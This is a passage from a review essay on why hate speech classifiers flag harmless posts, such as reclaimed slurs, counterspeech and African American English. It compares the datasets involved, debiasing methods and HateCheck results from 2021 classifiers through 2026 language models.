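Differences in base rates can't explain how the three classifiers compared on harmless uses of keywords. A classifier trained on a mostly offensive corpus starts from a high probability of offence. Davidson is 83% harmful, compared with about a third for AbuseEval and Founta, so its classifier should be the most likely to flag harmless tweets. But Yin and Zubiaga found that it was the best of the three on harmless keyword uses, although it sometimes labelled harmless tweets without keywords as offensive, which the other two seldom did.

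Some statistics are hard to interpret without another base rate, the share of test posts that contain keywords. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch. Nearly 73% of its false positives on DynaHate, a hate speech corpus, contained profanity, and the researchers suspect that AutoMod relies too heavily on swear words. The figure would support this if profanity were much less common in DynaHate's harmless posts overall. If 73% of those also contained profanity, AutoMod would be flagging harmless posts at the same rate with or without it.

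Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect. GPT-4o was far more likely to flag a harmless Civil Comments post if it contained an offensive term, but 70% of its false positives in that dataset contained none, because fewer than 5% of the harmless posts had such a term.

### Dialect and word replacement

Slurs and swear words are more common in some dialects than in others, so the effects of vocabulary and dialect are hard to separate. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found two topics that were especially prevalent among the tweets labeled abusive in Founta's dataset, one of which was strongly associated with African American English.

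*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* compared tweets in African American English and Standard American English, both overall and among tweets containing the same keyword. Overall, the Davidson-trained classifier labelled 17.3% of African American English tweets and 6.5% of Standard American English tweets "offensive", a ratio of 2.65. The ratio fell to 1.20 among tweets with the n-word and to 1.00 among tweets with the b-word.

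Even the ratio of 1.20 mostly reflects which harmful label the classifier chose. It labelled tweets with the n-word "hate speech" less often when they were in African American English (58% against 65%). With the two harmful labels combined, it flagged over 99% of these tweets in both dialects, which left dialect almost no room to affect whether a tweet was flagged.

The n-word and the b-word don't account for most of the gap between the dialects in how often tweets are flagged. The n-word appeared in 2.25% of the tweets in African American English and 0.15% of the others, and the b-word appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. If the classifier flagged every tweet containing either word, those tweets would contribute about 3.3 percentage points to the total gap of 13.8 points. The rest must come from other keywords, harmless features of the dialect or real differences in how often the tweets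 are offensive.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, tested vocabulary more directly by changing the words. They fine-tuned one BERT classifier on Davidson and another on about half of Founta, and ran both on 50,000 tweets that were very likely in African American English. They then took about 6,000 tweets with swear words and replaced those words with milder ones of similar meaning. For instance, "ass" became "butt" and the b-word became "people". The table shows the share that each classifier gave any harmful label:

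| Classifier trained on | All tweets | Tweets with swear words | The same tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 29% | 99% | 66% |
| Founta | 25% | 96% | 57% |

This is good evidence that the words themselves affect the classification, because the rest of each tweet stayed the same. The rate for the Founta classifier's "hate speech" label fell from 27.9% to 5.5%, about the rate for all the African American English tweets, so the words seem to explain nearly all of the excess.

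However, most of the tweets kept a harmful label, partly because the replacement was imperfect. When the researchers checked 50 tweets by hand, 78% had no swear words left and kept their meaning. If the replacement failed in the other 22% and these kept their original flag rate, the Davidson classifier would still have flagged about 57% of the properly reworded tweets, almost twice its rate for the full set. Many of these tweets may be insults, and others may contain further words that the classifier associates with offence. Harris and colleagues had no human labels for them, so their experiment can measure how flags change but not how many false positives disappear.

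They also checked whether features of African American English grammar, such as "he be" or "finna", affected the results. The Davidson classifier labelled between 25% and 29% of tweets with each type of feature "offensive", compared with 28% of all the tweets. The Founta classifier's results also varied little. But every tweet in this comparison was already likely to be in African American English, so the results don't show how the classifiers would treat the same sentences with standard grammar.

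In a smaller test, Chilwant and colleagues ran the tweet "She is thick though? Wtf!!" through an off-the-shelf profanity checker. The checker's score fell from 57% to 12% when they removed "Wtf". This score was only one of the inputs to their classifier, which gave the original tweet a 69.5% probability of being offensive. They don't report the classifier's probability without "Wtf", so the test doesn't show how removing the word affects the classifier.

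Their classifier also made mistakes on tweets without swear words. It rated a tweet that called American soldiers in the Second World War "Antifa anti-fascists too" as 74% likely to be offensive. They attribute this to the many offensive tweets about politics in their training data.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found similar shortcuts in a classifier trained on the Davidson dataset. Apart from words in the hate speech lexicon, the most influential features in misclassified tweets included "white", "trash", "you" and punctuation marks. Masking these features changed the predicted label substantially more often than masking a random word or symbol, which changed it 1.8% of the time.

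Language models also respond to such cues, though the effect can be small. Wang and colleagues put different introductions before the same 5,000 harmless comments and had models rate their toxicity. GPT-3.5 wrongly rated 2.1% of the comments as toxic when the introduction was "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:" and 1.0% when it was neutral.

### Meanings missing from the training corpus

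A classifier can't learn that a word has a harmless meaning from a corpus in which that meaning never appears. Its predictions also depend on which words the corpus covers. In the Waseem and Hovy corpus, the racist tweets are mostly anti-Muslim, and only a handful of all tweets contain the n-word. The classifier trained on this corpus in *Racial Bias* labelled about 1% of tweets with the n-word racist, but about 95% of tweets with the b-word sexist. The n-word result fits the limited form of the frequency explanation, because a very rare word gives a classifier little to learn from.

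Missing meanings could also explain why a wide range of keywords helped in Yin and Zubiaga's cross-dataset tests. Davidson's normal tweets contain many slurs about nationality and class, which are uncommon in the other two corpora, so a classifier trained on Davidson gets more examples of their harmless meanings. Testing this would require error rates for each word and meaning, but Yin and Zubiaga report results only for all keywords together.

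In other cases, the corpus contains harmless uses of a slur, but annotators have labelled them as harmful. Yin and Zubiaga quote a tweet from the Founta dataset that uses the n-word in a reclaimed way but is labelled "hateful". They found that Davidson's annotators consistently labelled similar uses "offensive". Collecting more such tweets and labelling them the same way would only strengthen the association between the slur and the harmful label that causes the error.

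## What happens when the training data or the training method is changed

One way to test what causes a model's errors is to change the training data or the training method and measure the errors again. This is more direct than comparing existing corpora, which differ in too many ways at once to show the cause. If false positives come from a learned association between a word and the offensive label, weakening that association should reduce them. It may also make the model miss more abuse, since the association often helps the model detect it.

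Most experiments that change the training data or method deal with identity words such as "gay" and "Muslim". These words are harmless in themselves, so a model can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. But a slur is evidence of abuse, so a method that works for "gay" could easily fail for the f-slur.

### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues tried to repair the classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. For each affected identity word, they added harmless texts containing the word until the toxic share of examples with it matched that of the whole corpus. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short. The new texts came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless. They labelled 1,000 of these texts as a check, and 99.5% were harmless. In total, they added 4,620 texts to the original 127,820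 comments. For a control model, they instead added 4,620 random texts from the same source.

Adding harmless examples to balance a word also makes the word more common in the training data. If a word occurs in a fraction $t$ of toxic comments and a fraction $a$ of all $N$ comments, balancing it takes about $N(t-a)$ harmless examples. For "gay" that is roughly 3,200, which made the word about six times as frequent. If frequency alone caused the false positives, adding these examples should have increased them.

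The researchers tested the models on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I hate all [identity]" and "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything". Their main measure was how much the false positive rate (FPR) for each word differed from the overall rate, added up over all the words:

$$\sum_{w} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_w\right|$$

They also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

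| | Original data | Random additions | Targeted additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in false positive rate | 74.1 | 77.7 | 52.9 |
| Variation in false negative rate | 36.7 | 36.9 | 30.7 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

The variation in false positive rates fell by 29% with the targeted additions and rose slightly with the random ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged every harmless sentence would have no variation at all, so this drop alone doesn't show that false positives fell. But the AUC on the templates also improved, and the AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed. For identity words, this is good evidence that association with the toxic label matters and frequency alone does not.

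### Posts written to fool the model

Wikipedia articles are easy to collect, but they don't look much like hateful posts. For *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had annotators write harder examples. They started with a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 posts, 22% of them hateful or toxic, from 11 existing corpora. Twenty trained annotators then wrote posts to try to fool the model. After each of four rounds, the researchers added the new posts to the training data and trained a new model, which the annotators tried to fool in the following round. From the second round on, half of the new posts were other posts with small edits that reversed the correct label, for instance by negating an attack or putting it in a quotation.

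| Round | Harmless entries the model got wrong | Hateful entries the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.6% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 31.7% |

The annotators became more skilled over time, so these figures probably understate the improvement. On HateCheck, the fixed set of short test posts, the model trained after the first round wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless posts and missed 9% of the hateful ones. The model used in the fourth round wrongly flagged 7% and missed 5%.

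Adding the first round of entries made the model worse on HateCheck's harmless posts, perhaps because 65% of the new entries were hateful. The second round was evenly split between hateful and non-hateful entries. A model trained only on its roughly 8,000 training entries had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.75 on test entries from the fourth round, compared with 0.61 for the model trained on the 468,928 older posts. Part of that difference must come from the new training and test entries following the same definition of hate.

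The HateCheck result also calls for some caution because, in the second round, Vidgen and colleagues told annotators to exploit weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests, and Vidgen worked on both projects. They found only 21 near-identical posts between the two datasets, but a model can benefit from similar examples without seeing the exact sentences.

### When edited examples make things worse

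Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, studied small edits that reverse a post's label. The hate speech edits came from Vidgen's annotators, and the sexism edits came from crowd workers. They trained one set of classifiers on original posts only and another on a mixture of originals and edits, then tested both on HateCheck and on real tweets that contain identity words.

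| Task, classifier and test | False positives, originals only | False positives, with edits | Missed, originals only | Missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, BERT, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, logistic regression, tweets | 12% | 31% | 93% | 53% |
| Sexism, BERT, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, logistic regression, tweets | 19% | 29% | 71% | 56% |
| Hate speech, BERT, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
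| Hate speech, logistic regression, HateCheck | 45% | 50% | 47% | 28% |
| Sexism, BERT, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Sexism, logistic regression, HateCheck | 32% | 60% | 65% | 32% |

The edits increased false positives in seven of the eight comparisons and reduced misses in all of them. This is probably partly because the edited data led the classifiers to flag more text overall. The sum of the two error rates fell in every comparison except sexism with BERT on HateCheck, so in most cases a higher threshold might undo some of the increase in false positives. The researchers don't report false positives at equal miss rates, which would show whether it does.

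The exception is the BERT classifier for hate speech on HateCheck, where false positives fell from 24% to 8%, close to the 7% that Vidgen and colleagues reached. But the same classifier made more false positives on real tweets after the same change in training, so improvement on HateCheck doesn't guarantee improvement on real posts.

The type of edit mattered too. An annotator can make a sexist post harmless by replacing "women" with a word for something else. The word "women" then appears only in the sexist version, which strengthens its association with the sexist label. Negating the statement instead keeps the word in both versions, so the model has to use the context. Sen and colleagues found that edits to identity words tended to produce the highest false positive rates. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds reduced false positives without lowering F1.

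### Penalising reliance on particular words

Another approach changes the training objective instead of the data. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained a logistic regression on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They picked 25 words that name groups, including "muslim", "jews", "black" and "women", from those with the largest weights. They then fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the importance of those 25 words.

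To measure a word's importance, they compare the model's score for a post with its score when padding replaces the word. A single comparison could depend heavily on the surrounding words, so they repeat it with other surroundings that a language model suggests. The importance of word $w$ is the average difference:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the model's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate", $x$ is the post with sampled surroundings, and $x \setminus w$ is the same text without the word. Training then minimises

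$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $S$ is the list of 25 words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes a word's average effect towards zero, but it still lets the word matter in combination with others. "Black" can contribute to a high score in a racist sentence as long as it doesn't raise the score in most sentences.

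For the main test, Kennedy and colleagues used 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain the listed words and that they assumed to be free of hate speech. The false positive rates for Gab in the table follow from their precision and recall:

| Method | False positives, news articles | False positives, Gab posts | Missed hate, Gab posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22% | 9% | 33% |
| Deleting the 25 words | 10% | 9% | 40% |
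| Penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 17% | 9% | 31% |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Deleting the words halves the false positives on news articles, which confirms that the words cause many of them. But the model then misses more hate, because the deleted words showed which group a post was about. The strong penalty reduces false positives on news articles just as much without making the model miss more hate. It seems to raise false positives on Gab, though, where the model may be relying more on other words that hateful and harmless posts share. The weaker penalty has a smaller benefit but no visible drawback. On a second corpus, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty cut false positives on news articles from 8% to 5%, with almost no change in the share of hate that the model missed.

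The method depends on a good list. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, applied it to a corpus of misogynistic tweets. When they removed "woman" and "women" from the list, the average AUC on template sentences fell from 0.78 to 0.69, slightly below the 0.71 of an ordinary BERT.

### Spreading attention without a list

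Attanasio and colleagues propose a penalty that applies to every word. When BERT builds its representation of a word, it gives each word in the post an attention weight, which determines how much that word contributes. The weights add up to 1. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$, averaged over the attention heads and rescaled, the attention entropy of word $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

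Entropy is lowest when all the attention goes to one word and highest when every word gets the same amount. With $H^{\ell}$ as the average entropy in layer $\ell$, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

Training therefore rewards the model for using more of the post. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on English and Italian tweets labelled for misogyny, and on the English part of MLMA, a hate speech corpus in which 88% of the tweets are labelled hateful. They then tested the model on template sentences containing identity words.

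The AUC in the table compares harmless sentences that contain a given identity word with hateful sentences that don't. The error rates are estimates based on the two F1 scores in the paper. Because half the templates are hateful, those scores determine both rates, though only approximately if the scores are averages over several training runs.

| Corpus | AUC, before and after | Estimated false positives, before and after | Estimated misses, before and after |
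|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 0.67 → 0.75 | 56% → 57% | 25% → 14% |
| Misogyny, Italian | 0.48 → 0.49 | 88% → 88% | 17% → 14% |
| MLMA | 0.67 → 0.71 | 26% → 93% | 69% → 2% |

The AUC improved on all three corpora, but the estimated false positive rate did not fall on any of them. On MLMA, the new classifier seems to have flagged almost everything. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can rise even when the classifier's decisions get worse. A threshold chosen for the templates might turn the better ranking into fewer false positives, except in Italian, where the AUC stayed slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

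Results on real tweets were a little better. On the English misogyny test set, the F1 scores imply that false positives fell from about 37% to 34%, while misses rose from 22% to 23%.

The entropy measure also gives some indication of which words a model relies on most. In ordinary fine-tuned BERT models, the words with the narrowest attention were mostly slurs, sexual terms and insults. Attanasio and colleagues note that many of these words are strongly tied to one label but not very common. In their figures, the n-word is associated with the hateful class 92% of the time. The words with the narrowest attention appeared in 4.7% of training texts on average, compared with 32.5% for the most frequent words. This supports the view that a word's association with a label matters more than its frequency, although 4.7% of these corpora is still around 200 tweets, more than enough for a model to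 learn from. Attention is only a rough guide to a word's influence on the label.

### Do these results apply to slurs?

There is much less evidence on slurs. Attanasio and colleagues list harmless tweets that ordinary BERT misclassified and their method classified correctly, including "I'm just a sk*nk for understanding the basics of life!" They chose these tweets as illustrations, so the list can't show how often the method corrects such errors. One of the tweets is an obscene insult addressed to a man, which counts as harmless only because the corpus is about misogyny.

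Sen and colleagues included slurs in the word list used to select tweets for the hate speech test, but they don't report separate results for slurs. HateCheck also contains harmless posts with slurs, but the overall score of Vidgen and colleagues' model combines these with harmless posts that contain identity words and other kinds of harmless posts.

The penalty on identity words may increase a model's reliance on slurs. Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average importance before and after training with the penalty. "Muslim" fell by 1,855 places, but the n-word stayed at the top. A short form of the f-slur rose by 35 places, and "bastard" rose by 814. This shift makes sense for detecting hate, because the model has to use something in place of the identity words. But it could make false positives on reclaimed or quoted slurs more likely, and they didn't test for that.

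Adding slurs to the penalised list would be risky, because pushing a slur's average importance to zero would discard useful evidence. A penalty that applied only above a moderate level of importance might work better.

Balancing the data has a similar problem. If 800 of the 1,000 posts containing a slur are offensive, adding 600 harmless posts that contain it is enough to stop the slur from triggering a flag by itself in the simple logistic regression. Lowering the offensive share to 9.6%, the toxic share that Dixon's team measured in the Wikipedia comments, would take more than 7,000 harmless posts, and the model would learn almost no association between the slur and offence. The added text would also have to include the right kinds of harmless use. Encyclopedia articles might discuss a slur, but they contain few examples of friends using it with each other.

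### Correcting the labels

All these methods treat the original training labels as correct. If annotators labelled a friendly use of the n-word as offensive, the classification loss will still train the model to flag such uses, whatever penalty the researchers add.

In 2021, researchers applied general-purpose debiasing methods to classifiers that too often flagged swear words, identity words and African American English as toxic, but the methods had limited success. Automatically changing suspect labels on tweets in African American English was more effective at weakening the association between the dialect and the toxic label. This suggests that much of the problem lies in the labels, and that a model can learn its training data very well and still reproduce the annotators' mistakes.

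Wrong labels also make a fix look less effective than it is. If a classifier learned to label the Davidson corpus's 2,161 informal uses of the n-word as harmless, a test against the original labels would count them all as missed abuse, or about 10% of the corpus's offensive and hateful tweets. Researchers might then reject the better classifier.

### Asking several questions instead of one

Large language models make it possible to split the decision about whether a post is hate speech into parts. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about each post. One question is whether the post contains a slur, and another is whether the writer endorses the message or is quoting, reporting or satirising it. The model answers each question separately, without seeing its other answers or being asked whether the post is hate speech. A decision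 tree trained on labelled posts then uses the ten answers to classify the post.

In principle, the tree can learn that a slur counts as hate only when the writer endorses the message. But it learns from the same kind of labels as any other classifier. If most training posts with slurs are labeled hateful, the tree may flag every post where the answer to the slur question is "yes". This shortcut would be easy to find, because anyone can read the tree's rules. None of the ten questions is about reclaimed slurs. Each final branch must also cover at least 1% of the training data, so a rare kind of harmless use may never get its own rule.

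Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with asking a model directly whether a post is hate speech. On HateCheck, the AUC of Google's Gemma 3 12B rose from 0.84 to 0.93. The checklist had the advantage of training labels, explanations and worked examples, so the split into questions may not be the only reason. They also compared it with fine-tuning, again measured by AUC on HateCheck:

| Trained on | Fine-tuned BERT | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B | Checklist with Gemma 3 12B |
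|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| HateXplain | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Stormfront | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement over BERT seems to come from the larger model, since fine-tuning Gemma works at least as well as the checklist. The checklist can be more reliable, though. Mistral 24B fine-tuned on HateXplain had an AUC of only 0.52 on HateCheck, while the checklist with the same model reached 0.95. All these comparisons use AUC, which doesn't show how many harmless posts either method would flag at a given threshold.

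In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) treat a slur as a reason to examine a post more closely. Their program searches the post for 3,904 derogatory English terms from Wiktionary. If it finds one, a language model reads the post with a description of the term's offensive and harmless meanings, and decides whether this use is derogatory. The model's instructions cover quotations and reclaimed language. A second check looks for attacks on groups without using the list, and the program flags a post if either check is positive.

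On English tweets, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, 94% of the word-based check's flags were correct, but the check found only 29% of the hate speech. Adding it to the general check raised recall from 0.76 to 0.89 and lowered precision only from 0.93 to 0.92. With a much smaller Llama-based model, recall rose from 0.78 to 0.82 and precision fell from 0.87 to 0.82, so a weaker model may still too often label a listed word derogatory.

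These results depend on how we count disputed tweets. If they all count as harmless, the precision of the combined program with Claude falls from 0.92 to 0.47. Liartis and colleagues also regard some casual uses as derogatory even when they attack nobody, such as telling a friend "don't be such a sissy". Liartis and colleagues don't report a separate false positive rate for harmless tweets with slurs.

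Other researchers now train models to recognise reclaimed slurs directly. MultiPRIDE, a shared task at the 2026 EVALITA evaluation campaign, covers slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed in several languages. One entry, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), takes a hierarchical approach. Another, *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026), argues for specialised collections of reclaimed language to test whether models suppress it. Such collections could supply the harmless examples that general hate speech corpora lack, if the annotators know how the community uses the words.

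## Which harmless uses are still flagged, from 2021 classifiers to current language models

A classifier's overall error rate on harmless posts can hide a kind of post that it nearly always gets wrong. HateCheck divides its posts by kind into 29 tests, 18 with hateful posts and 11 with harmless ones. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. The interviewees' most common concern was that systems flag counterspeech, in which someone quotes an abuser to call them out.

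### Four classifiers in 2021

Röttger and colleagues tested two fine-tuned BERT models, one trained on Davidson and one on Founta, and two commercial systems, Perspective and SiftNinja. They used Perspective's score for identity attacks with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the share of posts that each system flagged as hateful. Every flag is a mistake except in the last row, which is there for comparison:

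| Kind of post | Posts | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing that insults nobody | 100 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Slur homonyms | 30 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 67% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 173 | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 141 | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
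| Neutral statements about a group | 126 | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Hateful posts with a slur | 144 | 60% | 41% | 66% | 50% |

SiftNinja's low rates in several rows mean little, because it flagged only 9% of all the hateful posts.

None of the four systems had trouble with plain swearing, but all of them flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. These results give no sign that the systems could distinguish the two uses. They also don't show that the systems were more likely to flag a slur when it was reclaimed. The two tests don't seem to use the same set of slurs, and the hateful one may include rarer words that hardly appeared in the training data.

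Classifiers do worst on negated hate, which usually contains no slur. A post saying that nobody in a group deserves to die contains an identity word and a violent phrase, which were apparently enough for classifiers to flag it. Slur keywords are therefore only one of the shortcuts behind these errors.

### The same corpus with different labels

The results for individual reclaimed slurs are more revealing. These are the numbers of harmless posts that each system wrongly flagged:

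| Reclaimed slur | Posts | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The n-word spelled with a final "-a" | 19 | 2 | 19 | 19 |
| The f-slur | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| The short form of the f-slur | 16 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| "Queer" | 15 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| The b-word | 15 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The model trained on the Davidson corpus flagged only 2 of the 34 posts containing the "-a" spelling or the b-word. An earlier logistic regression trained on the same corpus had flagged nearly every tweet containing either word. The words were equally frequent in both cases, but the labels differed. The earlier study kept "offensive" as a separate harmful label, while Röttger and colleagues merged it with "neither". Davidson's annotators had usually labeled the b-word offensive, not hateful.

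This is probably the clearest evidence on real slurs that a word's association with the label matters more than its frequency. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two studies used different kinds of classifier and different test posts, and 34 posts is a small sample. But flagging fell from nearly everything to almost nothing, and a difference in model type seems unlikely to explain that.

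The Davidson model's success with these two words doesn't show that it used context. A model that ignored the b-word would do equally well on these posts and would miss insults that contain it. Merging the labels may also have made the model less accurate on posts about women. In a test where posts differed only in the group they named, and about three quarters were hateful, the Davidson model was right on 35% of the posts about women and 69% to 74% of those about the other groups.

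The training weights may explain some of the other errors. Hateful posts made up only 5.8% of Davidson and 5.0% of Founta, so Röttger and colleagues gave each one more weight during training. As with the Danish classifier, such weights mean that a word can trigger a flag even when a smaller share of the posts containing it are hateful. If the weights made the two classes count equally, that share would only need to be about 6%, which a word like "queer" could reach in Davidson even if most tweets containing it were harmless.

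### Slurs in real posts

The posts in HateCheck are short and unambiguous because the researchers wrote them that way. The slur corpus by Kurrek and colleagues consists of Reddit comments by 37,133 different users, and shows how the kinds of harmless use compare in number:

| Use of the slur | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 52% |
| Quotation, counterspeech, discussion and similar | 16,729 | 42% |
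| Homonym | 1,998 | 5% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 1% |

People in this corpus quote, discuss or object to slurs about 30 times as often as they reclaim them. A classifier that handled every reclaimed slur correctly but flagged all the other uses would therefore still produce nearly all of the false positives. The proportions depend on which communities the researchers chose, but a different choice probably wouldn't change the order.

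Harmless uses also differ between slurs. About 59% of the comments with the f-slur or the t-slur were derogatory, compared with 38% of those with the n-word, so a filter that flagged every comment with the n-word would be wrong more often than right. Nearly all the homonyms (96%) involved the t-slur, mostly in comments about cars.

Kurrek's co-author Saleem later used the corpus to test whether information from outside the comment helps. In *Abusive Language Through the Lens of Online Communities* (2021), Saleem also gave models a numerical representation of the Reddit community where each comment appeared. Communities with similar topics and similar attitudes towards a group get similar representations. Adding these representations reduced the models' false positives, and knowing the community reduced false positives for human annotators too. Some of the information needed to judge a slur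 is therefore outside the comment, and changing the weight a model gives the word can't supply it.

Another test set, COLD-EN, appeared in the *Special Issue on Offensive Language* edited by Ruppenhofer, Siegel and Struß (2020). It is unrelated to the Chinese corpus called COLD. Palmer, Carr and colleagues collected 2,016 posts, and three linguistics students labelled each one. By majority vote, 1,012 posts contain a slur, and 392 of those are not offensive. All 392 are categorised as "reclaimed" in COLD-EN, so the category can also include posts that quote or discuss a slur.

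Palmer and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of BERT, including two on OLID and its much larger 2020 successor. Most did poorly on the "reclaimed" posts. These posts may even be easier to classify than average, because the researchers took their candidates from Davidson tweets that most of the original annotators had called neither hateful nor offensive. Reclaimed uses that crowd workers mistook for insults were therefore less likely to be included. However, the students' agreement on whether a post contained a slur was only 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

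### HateCheck in 2025 and 2026

Large language models can classify posts from a written instruction, without fine-tuning on labelled examples. In 2025, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* reported HateCheck results for three fairly small ones. Llama-3-8B did best, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.85 when the prompt contained no definition of hate speech. But it misclassified about 94% of one kind of counterspeech, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!", which is worse than any of the 2021 systems did on counterspeech. The researchers suggest that the models still rely on specific words or sentence structures, though they didn't test this by changing the words.

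Newer models do far better overall. For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, researchers ran HateCheck on four language models from Chinese developers on 24 and 25 September 2026. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful posts and the accuracy on harmless posts. The 2021 figures in the table follow from the two accuracies that Röttger and colleagues published for each system:

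| System | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| SiftNinja, 2021 | 0.48 |
| BERT trained on Davidson, 2021 | 0.56 |
| BERT trained on Founta, 2021 | 0.57 |
| Perspective, 2020 | 0.69 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, 2026 | 0.953 |
| Hy4 Preview, 2026 | 0.959 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, 2026 | 0.965 |
| DeepSeek Flash, 2026 | 0.966 |

Many of the remaining errors are on the same kinds of posts as before. GLM, a language model from 2026, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless posts about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 false positives on posts about Black people contained reclaimed slurs. The only such slur in Röttger's breakdown is the n-word with a final "-a", which appears in 19 posts. If all eight errors come from those posts, GLM flagged 42% of them and only about 5% of the other harmless posts about Black people. The BERT model trained on Davidson, a small classifier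 with favourable labels for this word, flagged 2 of the 19.

The higher rate for Black people therefore comes mainly from which posts HateCheck contains. Among sentences that differ only in the group they name, GLM's excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. False positives on posts about gay people were also concentrated in reclaimed slurs and homonyms.

MiniMax did worst on quotations. It wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, whichever group the quotation was about. In 2020, Perspective classified 27 of the same 173 posts correctly. MiniMax's explanations often acknowledged the quotation but still cited the derogatory phrase as a problem. Such explanations don't necessarily describe how a model reached its answer, but if these are roughly accurate, MiniMax identified the context and still applied a rule that repeating a hateful phrase is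 itself hateful.

The high scores may overstate how well recent models handle harmless uses of slurs. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so these models may have seen it in training. *A Modular Taxonomy* raises this possibility for Llama-3, which did better on HateCheck without a definition than with one. A good result on a HateCheck test also rules out only a particular weakness, and reclaimed slurs in real posts are much less clear than in test sentences such as "I'm the freshest [n-word] in the room".

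### Nine systems and three reclaimed slurs

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested systems on 300 posts from the IYKYK collection by Chance and colleagues, with 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word. Members of the targeted groups had judged whether each slur was reclaimed, assuming that the post's author belonged to the group. The majority vote was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts.

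Chance and Chang compared Perspective with four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four systems built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), partly because platforms need a replacement for Perspective. They describe it as deprecated and quote a notice on its website that its developers are "setting our sights on new challenges".

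They measured agreement with the community's majority vote as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of posts on which the system and the majority agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned its labels at the same rates but independently of the other. Across all three slurs, kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30, and it was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, it was negative for every system except Llama 3, which reached 0.04.

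WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Its accuracy was 0.37. Because it labelled about 96% of the posts derogatory, the agreement expected by chance ($p_e$) is roughly 0.42, which gives a kappa of about −0.08. Labelling every post "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

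Models built for moderation did not consistently do better than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma had a higher F1 than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but GPT-4o did slightly better than Omni-Moderation, and Llama 3 and LlamaGuard 3 were practically tied.

These results come with several limitations:

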